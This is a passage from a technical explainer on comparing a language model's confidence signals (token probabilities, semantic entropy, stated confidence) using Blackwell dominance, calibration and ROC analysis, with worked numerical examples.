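# Ranking a Language Model's Confidence Signals by Blackwell Informativeness

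## Three signals of confidence and how each is read

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers have looked for measurable signals of how likely an answer is to be right. Three are widely used: the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question again, and the confidence it states in words or numbers.

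The three signals often disagree, so a user has to decide which one to trust. Under a demanding criterion from the statistician David Blackwell, one signal ranks at least as high as another only if every user who reasons by Bayes' rule would do at least as well with it, whatever that user has at stake.

A museum editor writing a wall label asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers "Thomas Jefferson". The editor can print that or spend a few minutes checking a reference book. Suppose relying on a right answer saves one unit of effort, and printing a wrong one does harm equivalent to four units. If the answer is right with probability p, relying on it has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8, the editor's acceptance threshold. Someone writing pub quiz questions might have a threshold of 0.5.

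The editor does not know whether this particular answer to the question is correct. A signal is anything the editor can observe about the answer whose distribution differs between correct and incorrect answers.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and temperature

Models handle text in tokens. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though common words tend to get a token of their own, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain. The vocabulary is large: Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give a figure of 199,997 tokens for one that OpenAI uses. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

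p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the sampling temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token gets probability 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2.

The program draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. As T approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature in effect changes the language model, so a reading at one temperature does not apply at another.

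A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and negative for any other. Programmers prefer logarithms because they turn long products of small numbers into sums. Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities as "logprobs".

### Token score

The plainest token score is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer s of N tokens to a question x, it is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

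log p(s | x) = Σ log p(s(i) | s(1), …, s(i−1), x)

Suppose the model gave "Thomas" a probability of 0.45 and then gave "Jefferson" 0.98. The sequence probability is 0.44. Every further token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers score low whatever their content. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities before undoing the logarithm, as in the formula that Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use:

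length-normalised probability = exp( (1/N) Σ log p(s(i) | s(1), …, s(i−1), x) )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.66.

Length normalisation can also raise an answer's score when the model merely adds easy words. Suppose the model instead writes "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson", with the same doubt about "Thomas" and a probability of 0.97 on each of the eight extra words. The claim is the same and the sequence probability drops to 0.35, but the length-normalised score climbs to 0.90 because the easy words dilute the one doubtful token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as asserting that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, which they grant is only sometimes approximately valid.

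Both scores also measure the model's uncertainty about wording as well as about fact, and no averaging removes this problem. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low log-probability even though the model hardly ever generates a rival claim.

One way round this is to list the candidate answers under letters and read only the probability of each letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format, in which each option corresponds to a single token. The score is then a softmax over the option letters alone:

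P(B) = exp(z(B)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D))]

If options A to D are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams and Washington, with logits of 1.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0, Jefferson gets a probability of 0.60. But someone has to supply the options, and the editor's question didn't include any.

### Sampling dispersion

To measure sampling dispersion, the user asks the model the same question k times at a temperature above zero and looks at how much the answers vary. This requires no token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues give an example with the editor's question, for which the five sampled answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington.

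The simplest measure is the agreement share, the fraction of the k samples that mean the same as the given answer. For Jefferson it is 2/5, or 0.40. If the editor had received "James Monroe" instead, the share would be 0.20.

The other common measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Entropy is a standard measure of spread. It is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Their new idea was to compute it over meanings instead of strings. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and take the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

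SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over meaning groups c

The paper uses the capital of France as an example. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 in natural-log units. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but merging the two Paris answers gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

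Most of the difficulty is in grouping the answers. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and they used a smaller language model trained on textual entailment to judge this. Grouping k answers this way takes up to k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Because having the same meaning is transitive, each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing group, so the five answers in the presidents example need eight comparisons instead of ten. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to judge entailment. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) doesn't use entailment. It represents each answer as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and groups answers by the distance between their vectors.

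Any of these methods can group answers badly. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where the method separated answers giving "1 October 1998" from those giving only "1998", so the entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

Where token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues replace p(c) by the share of samples in the group, which they call discrete semantic entropy. The five presidents fall into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1, so

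SE = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 1.922 bits

against a maximum of log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits, which five different answers would produce. The estimator matters too. Kuhn and colleagues take the plain average of −log p(c) over the groups, without weighting by p(c), and on the same group shares that comes to 2.07 bits. An entropy figure is hard to interpret without the formula behind it.

Semantic entropy can change while agreement share stays the same. If the five samples fell into groups of 2, 2 and 1, Jefferson's agreement share would stay at 0.40, but the entropy would drop from 1.922 to 1.522 bits. Semantic entropy also has a single value for each question, so an editor given "Jefferson" and an editor given "Monroe" would both see 1.922 bits.

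### Stated confidence

The third signal is the confidence the model states in its own answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans called this "verbalized probability" in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a number such as "61%" or a label such as "medium". The training target for each answer was the model's accuracy on that type of problem. If the model got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type had the target 30%, even a correct answer to an easy problem. For labels, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, assigned a word to each, and read the word as the midpoint of its interval.

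Ordinary hedges such as "I believe" or "probably" can also signal confidence, though readers attach different probabilities to them. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent a hedge by a distribution over the probabilities readers might assign to it. These differences matter less to a user who records how often hedged answers are right. If answers hedged with "probably" turn out right 70% of the time, that user can read "probably" as a probability of 0.7.

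A third form asks for a rating of an answer that the prompt supplies. In the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The user then reads the probabilities of the two options and normalises them:

P(True) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If the model gives "(A)" 0.63 and "(B)" 0.27, P(True) is 0.70. In a longer version, the prompt first lists several sampled answers so that the rating can also draw on their dispersion. The five presidents come from a prompt of this kind, in which the answer to be rated was Monroe.

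Classifications differ on where to put P(True). Like a stated percentage, it is a judgement about an answer, but reading it requires log-probabilities. This report counts it as stated confidence because the model is judging an answer, not generating one. Without log-probabilities, the user sees only the word "True" or "False", which is a much coarser signal.

### Access and cost

The table lists the readings for "Thomas Jefferson". The samples come from Kadavath and colleagues. The token probabilities, logits and stated 85% are invented for illustration. The compute requirements follow the survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, with the calls for P(True) and grouping listed explicitly.

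| Signal | Reading | Access needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.44 | Log-probabilities | 1 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.66 | Log-probabilities | 1 |
| Softmax over option letters | 0.60 | Log-probabilities and a list of options | 1 |
| Agreement share | 0.40 | Text only | 5 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 1.922 bits | Text only | 5, plus the grouping |
| Stated number or phrase | 85% | Text only | 1, or 2 if asked for afterwards |
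| P(True) | 0.70 | Log-probabilities | 2 |

In the sampling rows, the answer under consideration is assumed to be one of the five samples. Farquhar and colleagues instead drew ten samples at temperature 1 and a separate answer at temperature 0.1, for a total of eleven calls.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read every logit. Users of a commercial API can read only what the provider returns, which has changed repeatedly. GPT-4's output probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues began their work but available by the time they published.

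Evidence on whether OpenAI's GPT-5 series returns log-probabilities comes mostly from developers' own tests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one participant quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another obtained the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternative tokens crashed on all but GPT-5.1. A developer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for labels. They had to set the reasoning effort to "none", and still got an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed schema. According to OpenAI's model guidance, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the newer GPT-6 family, offer the "none" setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the GPT-5 restriction still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return no log-probabilities.

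Google moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day, then began to fail with a message that the model did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These user reports may be out of date, so the only safe check is a test request. For many current commercial models, though, users will probably have only sampling dispersion and stated confidence.

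### Calibration and ranking

The editor now has seven readings and a threshold of 0.8. Taken at face value, the stated 85% clears the threshold and no other probability does. But none of these numbers has yet earned the right to count as the probability that the answer is right. For that the editor needs a record of graded answers. Suppose it covers twenty earlier answers to similar questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
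|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 85% | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

A score is calibrated if, among all answers with score c, a fraction c are right. This one is not: it is too high at every level. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the mismatch into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

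ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Here that is 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.24. The result depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use bins of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method looks better.

Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency observed at it, so 95% becomes 0.875, 85% becomes 0.50 and 60% becomes 0.25. The new number estimates the posterior, the probability that the answer is right given the signal. Without recalibration, an editor who relied on every answer stated at 85% or more would accept sixteen answers, eleven right and five wrong, for a total of 11 − 20 = −9. After recalibration, only the eight answers at 95% clear the threshold, for a total of 7 − 4 = +3. The Jefferson answer is right, but at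 0.50 it falls below the threshold, so the editor checks it in the reference book.

Eight answers are too few to estimate a frequency accurately, so practitioners often fit a smooth curve instead. Platt scaling, which Yeh and colleagues use, fits two constants to the log-odds of the score. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted one model by raising the softmax temperature to 2.5. Every such method needs graded answers that resemble the ones it will be applied to. Recalibration also converts an entropy, such as 1.922 bits, into a probability by measuring how often answers at that level are right.

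A user wants a score to be calibrated and also to separate right answers from wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this separation by plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off score is lowered. In the editor's record, a cut-off of 95% accepts 7 of 12 right answers and 1 of 8 wrong ones. A cut-off of 85% accepts 11 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and a cut-off of 60% accepts all the answers.

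The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The record contains 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 61 of them and ties in 26, so the AUROC is (61 + 13)/96 = 0.77. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

Recalibrating the record brought its ECE to zero but left the AUROC at 0.77, because the order of the three levels did not change. If the 60% answers had been right more often than the 85% ones, recalibration would have swapped them and changed the curve. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose five of ten answers are right, and every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the ECE is 0.48, and an editor who reads the scores as probabilities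 accepts all ten answers. If every answer scores 0.5 instead, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, so the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the editor tell right answers from wrong ones.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated cases between these extremes. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and made each answer right with a probability equal to the question's ease. One score was 1 with that same probability and 0 otherwise, drawn independently of whether the answer was right. It had an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.33. A score equal to the question's ease did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, although it ignored the answer. Semantic entropy also depends on the question alone. Such a score can show an editor which questions to look up, but it cannot help the editor choose between Jefferson and Monroe.

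## What it means for one signal to dominate another

AUROC counts every pair of one right and one wrong answer equally, regardless of what the user has at stake. Users with different stakes may therefore prefer different signals, even if both signals have the same AUROC.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and two signals each read either "high" or "low". Signal A reads "high" for 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so few right answers get a low reading. Signal B reads "high" for 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so few wrong answers get a high reading. If we pair a right answer with a wrong one at random, either signal gives the right answer the higher reading 45% of the time and ties 50% of the time. Counting ties as half, both signals have an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

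Bayes' rule turns each reading into a posterior probability that the answer is right. Right answers with a "high" from A make up 45% of all answers, and wrong answers with a "high" make up 25%, so the posterior after a "high" is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64.

| Signal | Reading | Share of answers | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 0.70 | 9/14 = 0.643 |
| A | low | 0.30 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| B | high | 0.30 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
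| B | low | 0.70 | 5/14 = 0.357 |

Suppose a user gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses 3 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting an answer. Accepting is worthwhile for this user only if the answer has at least a 0.75 probability of being right. Even answers that A rates "high" fall below this threshold, so with A the user rejects everything and gets 0. Answers that B rates "high" meet it, and accepting them gains the user an average of 0.25 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.10 per question.

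A user who loses only 1/3 on an error has a threshold of 0.25. With B, this user accepts every answer, because the posterior is 0.357 even after a "low". The expected utility is 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.333, the same as with no signal. A "low" from A puts the posterior below the threshold, so the user rejects those answers and gets 0.45 − 0.25/3 = 0.367.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | No signal | With A | With B |
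|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The museum editor, with a threshold of 0.8, should choose B. The pub quiz writer, at 0.5, has no reason to prefer either.

### Blackwell's theorem

Signal X dominates signal Y, in Blackwell's sense, when every Bayesian who maximises expected utility does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever the decision. Nobody could check this user by user, but Blackwell's theorem shows that it holds exactly when Y is a garbling of X, a condition that depends only on the signals.

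A garbling is a signal that someone could produce by looking at X's reading and then reporting something else, possibly at random, without knowing whether the answer is right. Write M(x, y) for the probability of reporting y after seeing x. These numbers cannot be negative, and for each x they add up to one. Y is a garbling of X if a single table M satisfies both of these lines for every reading y:

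P(y | right) = Σ P(x | right) M(x, y)

P(y | wrong) = Σ P(x | wrong) M(x, y)

Both sums run over the readings x. Using the same M in both lines is what keeps the reporter ignorant of correctness.

For example, suppose a reporter passes on A's reading 80% of the time and flips it at random the other 20%. The reported signal is "high" for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of right answers and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50% of wrong ones. No user does better with it than with A. The threshold-0.25 user gets 0.333 instead of 0.367, the quiz writer gets 0.12 instead of 0.20, and the two stricter users still get nothing. Flipping "high" to "low" only on wrong answers would improve on A, but it would not be a garbling, because the reporter would have to know which answers were wrong.

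A garbling can be deterministic. Rounding a stated 83% to 80% is a garbling because it merges distinct values. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of taking two independent readings and forgetting one. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of language-model agents. Any rule that aggregates the agents' outputs, such as a majority vote, is a garbling of the full set of outputs, so a Bayesian who sees all the outputs does at least as well as one who sees only the vote.

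Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments* ("experiment" was his word for a signal), proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original, however many states the world can be in. He proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then extended it to more states for signals with finitely many readings, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. The 1951 result is enough for answers that are either right or wrong, because there are only two states.

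### Why each direction holds

A garbling of a signal can't be better than the signal itself. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why with an imitation argument. If Y is a garbling of X, a user who has X can pass the reading through M and act on the output as a user of Y would. This gives the same expected payoff as having Y, for any stakes and any prior. Choosing the best action for X directly does at least as well.

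The converse is harder to prove. If Y is not a garbling of X, we have to find a user who does strictly better with Y.

Signals A and B show how. Take every garbling of A into two readings and plot it as a point, with the share of wrong answers that read "high" on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. The points fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.9), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.1). B sits at (0.1, 0.5), outside it. The parallelogram has no dents, because mixing two garblings gives another garbling, so a straight line can separate it from B. One line that works comes from the expression

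(share of right answers) − 3 × (share of wrong answers)

which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for B and never above 0 for a garbling of A. But this expression is just twice the expected payoff of a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 on a wrong one. The separating line has found the threshold-0.75 user from the table.

Liang's general proof, which follows one by the economist Henrique de Oliveira, has the same structure. The garblings of X form a closed, bounded, convex set in a space with one dimension for each pair of a reading and a state. If Y lies outside this set, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that each pair can be given a weight so that the weighted sum of Y's coordinates exceeds that of every garbling of X. The proof then treats Y's readings as the available actions and the weights as their payoffs in each state. A user with a uniform prior who takes the action corresponding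 to Y's reading gets a higher expected payoff than any strategy based on X would give.

The garbling condition doesn't include the prior, so dominance doesn't depend on what share of answers are right, as long as the signals' rates on right answers and on wrong answers stay the same. The payoffs do depend on that share. If 80% of answers were right instead of half, the editor would be the one with no preference between A and B, getting 0.32 from each.

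### Four equivalent tests

When an answer can only be right or wrong, these four statements about signals X and Y are equivalent:

1. A garbling matrix M turns X into Y.
2. X's ROC curve, made concave, is nowhere below Y's.
3. X's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of Y's.
4. Every user who can only accept or reject does at least as well with X as with Y.

**The garbling matrix.** For two-reading signals this comes down to solving two equations. To make B from A, let m be the probability of reporting "high" after a "high" from A, and n the probability of reporting "high" after a "low". Matching B's rates requires

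0.9m + 0.1n = 0.5 and 0.5m + 0.5n = 0.1

The only solution is m = 0.6 and n = −0.4, and a probability can't be negative. Making A from B would need a probability of 1.4, which is also impossible, so neither signal is a garbling of the other. More readings add more unknowns, but the conditions stay linear, so a linear-programming solver can check them.

Each point on an ROC curve represents a rule for accepting answers. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, describe dominance in terms of hypothesis tests. X dominates Y if, for every test based on Y, some test based on X has no higher probability of either kind of error. For answers, this means that for every rule based on Y, some rule based on X accepts at least as many right answers and no more wrong ones. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) concludes that a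 signal whose ROC curve is nowhere below another's performs at least as well under any penalties for false positives and false negatives.

A's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.9) to (1, 1), and B's runs between the same endpoints through (0.1, 0.5). If 10% of wrong answers are accepted, B accepts 50% of right answers and A accepts only 18%. If 50% of wrong answers are accepted, A accepts 90% of right answers and B accepts 72%. The curves cross at (0.357, 0.643).

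The straight segments count as part of the curve because a user can reach any point on them by randomising between the two ends. A dent in the curve doesn't matter because the user can randomise between the points on either side of it. *The VOROS* (2024) includes a proof that a curve's upper convex hull, the outline left after bridging every dent, dominates the curve.

But a dent usually means that the score has its readings in the wrong order, and then a Bayesian can do better than bridge it. Suppose a model's stated confidence takes three values:

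| Stated confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 85% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Here an answer given at 85% confidence is more likely to be right than one given at 95%. A user who lowers the cut-off from the top accepts the 95% answers first, which gets 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. For the same share of wrong answers, bridging the dent in the curve with a straight line gets 40% of the right answers, and accepting the 85% answers first gets 60%. Dominance depends on the curve with the readings sorted by posterior, which is always concave. If the score already ranks the readings correctly, sorting leaves the curve unchanged.

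The curve also shows which signal each user prefers. Rules that give a user the same expected payoff lie on a straight line, which *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls an iso-performance line. Its slope is the loss from an error divided by the gain from a right answer, times the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. To find the best rule, the user slides a line of that slope towards the upper left as far as it can go while still touching the curve. The line joining A's corner at (0.5, 0.9) to B's at (0.1, 0.5) has a slope of 1, the same as the quiz writer's iso-performance lines, so the quiz writer is indifferent between A and B.

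A more informative signal moves the user's belief further from where it started. Measuring this by variance alone would rank every pair of signals, including pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked, so the comparison uses mean-preserving spreads. X's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of Y's if one can get X's distribution by replacing each of Y's posteriors with a random value whose average is that posterior.

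The flipped version of A has posteriors of 0.597 and 0.342. When the flipped version is "high", A was "high" 90.3% of the time and "low" 9.7% of the time, so the posterior is 0.903 × 0.643 + 0.097 × 0.167 = 0.597. The posterior for "low" is also a weighted average of A's two posteriors. A's posteriors are therefore a mean-preserving spread of the flipped version's.

To test this without searching for the random values, Blackwell compared areas under the cumulative distributions of the posteriors. For a signal with finitely many readings, the area up to a point t is

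S(t) = Σ P(x) × max(0, t − posterior after x)

and X dominates Y exactly when X's area is at least as large as Y's at every t from 0 to 1. For A and B:

| t | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

If a user with threshold t gains 1 from each right answer accepted, the difference in payoff between the two signals equals their difference in area divided by 1 − t. At t = 0.75 this is 0.025/0.25 = 0.10, and at t = 0.25 it is 0.025/0.75 = 0.033, as in the payoff table.

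Blackwell gave a simpler test for signals with only two readings. X dominates Y if and only if the range between X's two posteriors contains the range between Y's. A's posteriors run from 0.167 to 0.643 and B's from 0.357 to 0.833. Neither range contains the other, so neither signal dominates. The flipped version's range, from 0.342 to 0.597, fits inside A's, so A dominates it.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) recalibrates people's probability judgements from two phases of an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, then applies the area test to them. Sampling error in real data needs separate treatment.

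**Accept-or-reject users.** It may seem surprising that these users are enough, since real decisions can have many options. Suppose the editor can also print the label with a hedge, which gains half a unit if the answer is right and loses half a unit if it is wrong. At posterior p, checking is worth 0, the hedged label is worth p − 0.5, and the plain label is worth 5p − 4. The editor picks whichever is largest, and the value of doing so is

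max(0, p − 0.5) + 4 × max(0, p − 0.875)

The editor's payoff is the payoff of an accept-or-reject user with a threshold of 0.5 plus a multiple of the payoff of a second such user with a threshold of 0.875. A signal that is at least as good for both users is therefore at least as good for the editor.

The same decomposition works for any decision about two states. As a function of the posterior, the value of choosing the best option is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Its slope never decreases, so it can be built from one straight line by adding a kink wherever the slope goes up. Each kink corresponds to one accept-or-reject user. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, points out that the straight line contributes the same amount under every signal, because posteriors average to the prior.

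Forecasters plot this test as a Murphy diagram, which shows a forecast's average loss at every threshold. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues drew one for solar-flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The curve for the US weather agency NOAA lay below the Korean Space Weather Agency's, so NOAA's forecast was better for every use. NOAA also had a lower loss than the Royal Observatory of Belgium at nearly every threshold, but that isn't enough for dominance. Murphy diagrams score the probabilities as stated, so they also penalise miscalibration. For calibrated forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves cross exactly as often as the ROC curves do. When A and B are read as posteriors, their curves cross once on each diagram, and the ordering of their payoffs reverses at a threshold of 0.5.

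### Why a higher AUROC is not enough

A and B have the same AUROC. B is A with right and wrong exchanged, and half the answers are right, so the two signals also have the same mutual information with correctness (0.147 bits). Their Brier scores, or mean squared errors, are also the same when the user reads the signals as posteriors (0.202). One can't tell from these numbers that A is worthless to the threshold-0.75 user or that B is worthless to the threshold-0.25 user.

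A clear lead on these measures doesn't establish dominance either. If A is improved so that it reads "high" for every right answer and still for half of the wrong ones, its AUROC rises to 0.75 and its mutual information to 0.311 bits, more than twice B's. But an answer marked "high" now has only a 2/3 probability of being right, so the threshold-0.75 user still gains nothing from A, compared with 0.10 from B.

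*The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) warns that the area under the curve can mislead when ROC curves cross. The area averages over the whole curve, but a given user operates at only one point on it. Rauh and colleagues note that a signal can have more mutual information than another under every possible prior and still not dominate it.

If X dominates Y and each signal's readings are ordered by posterior probability, X's ROC curve is never below Y's, so its AUROC is at least as high. A lower AUROC for X can therefore rule out dominance, but a higher one can't establish it. Dominance also implies that X's mutual information is at least as high as Y's.

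### A partial order

The order is only partial because it leaves pairs like A and B unranked. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) attributes the many incomparable pairs to the requirement that one signal dominate the other in every decision problem. Mu and colleagues call this condition hard to satisfy, especially when the user gets only one reading from each signal.

One of their examples shows that a small difference can break a ranking. Suppose wrong answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, while right answers tend to score higher, with density 0.5 + s at score s. A separate yes-or-no signal gives "yes" for half of the wrong answers and 62.5% of the right ones. The score dominates this signal because cutting the score at 0.5 reproduces those rates exactly. If the 62.5% rises to 63%, neither signal dominates the other. With half the answers right, a user with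 a threshold of 0.5 now does slightly better with the yes-or-no signal, but some stricter users still do better with the score, which also still has the higher AUROC (0.583 against 0.565).

Blackwell's own 1951 application of the order also left a pair unranked. A statistician knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to find out whether they are independent or associated in one specified way. The statistician can sample people who have the first trait, people who lack it, people who have the second, or people who lack the second. Sampling from the rarest group dominates the other choices, and sampling from the most common group is dominated by the rest. Neither of the two remaining choices dominates the other unless the traits' frequencies are equal or add up to one.

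Dominance also compares only having one signal with having the other, so it doesn't measure the value of having both. Liang points out that the rates alone don't determine how two signals vary together. The flipped version of A adds nothing for someone who already has A. But a separate signal could have the same rates, 74% and 50%, and make its mistakes independently of A's. A would dominate that signal too, yet a "high" from both would raise the posterior to 0.727, from 0.643 with a "high" from A alone, which would matter to a user with a threshold of 0.7.

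### Relabelling and calibration

Renaming a signal's readings doesn't change how informative it is, as long as different readings keep different names. Anyone can undo the renaming, so each version is a garbling of the other. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* therefore requires any sensible measure of informativeness to stay the same when readings are renamed, or when one reading is split into two copies that mean the same thing.

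An ROC curve drawn in the usual way, by lowering a cut-off, stays the same under relabelling only if the order of the scores is preserved. The three-valued stated confidence in the example above has an AUROC of 0.66. Swapping the 95% and 85% labels raises the AUROC to 0.74, but a Bayesian user learns exactly the same from either version, so the two are equivalent under Blackwell dominance.

So the order ignores calibration. It makes no difference whether A's readings carry the names "high" and "low", "99%" and "98%", or 0.643 and 0.167, because a Bayesian user knows how often answers with each reading are right and acts on that. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, offer the example of a forecast that gives a 99% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 1% whenever it isn't. It is off by a point each time, but anyone who has seen its record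 knows the weather for certain. (People who take scores at face value are another matter.)

Recalibration doesn't change a signal's place in the order if it keeps different scores different. Merging two scores also loses nothing if answers at both are right equally often, because a Bayesian would treat the two scores alike anyway. If the frequencies differ, merging the scores is a garbling that loses information.

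### When it matters which wrong answer the model gave

All four tests assume that the user cares only whether the answer is right. Rauh and colleagues construct two signals that are equally informative about correctness but differ in value. Their example is abstract, but it applies to a model that answers questions with dates written in numerals, such as 4/7.

Suppose a quarter of the dates are right, three eighths have the day and month swapped, and three eighths are wrong beyond repair. The user can print the date as given or swap the numbers first, and earns 1 if the printed date is correct. Two signals are available:

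| Signal | Right dates reading "high" | Swapped dates reading "high" | Irreparable dates reading "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E | all | 2/3 | none |

Signals D and E both read "high" for every right answer and for a third of all wrong ones, so they have the same ROC curve. With D, a user who prints the "high" dates as given and swaps the "low" ones earns 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 on average. With E, most of the swapped dates are marked "high", so the same policy earns only 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, and no other policy earns more with E. If the user instead earned 1 for printing a right date or deleting an irreparable one, the best average would be 0.625 with E and 0.5 with D, so with three states neither signal dominates the other.

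With three or more states, Blackwell's theorem still holds and the garbling matrix is still a valid test, but a single ROC curve is no longer enough to compare two signals. Dominance also becomes much rarer. Blackwell considered a signal that reads "high" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. It dominates another two-reading signal only if that signal's probability of "high" in the middle state is exactly halfway between its probabilities in the outer two, so an arbitrarily small change to the middle probability can end the dominance.

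## Fixing the answer, the questions and the grading before comparing

Both lines of the garbling test depend on whether an answer is right. If the two signals describe different sets of answers, "right" refers to different events for each signal and the test has no meaning. A ranking therefore requires both signals to describe the same answers to the same questions, with the same correctness labels.

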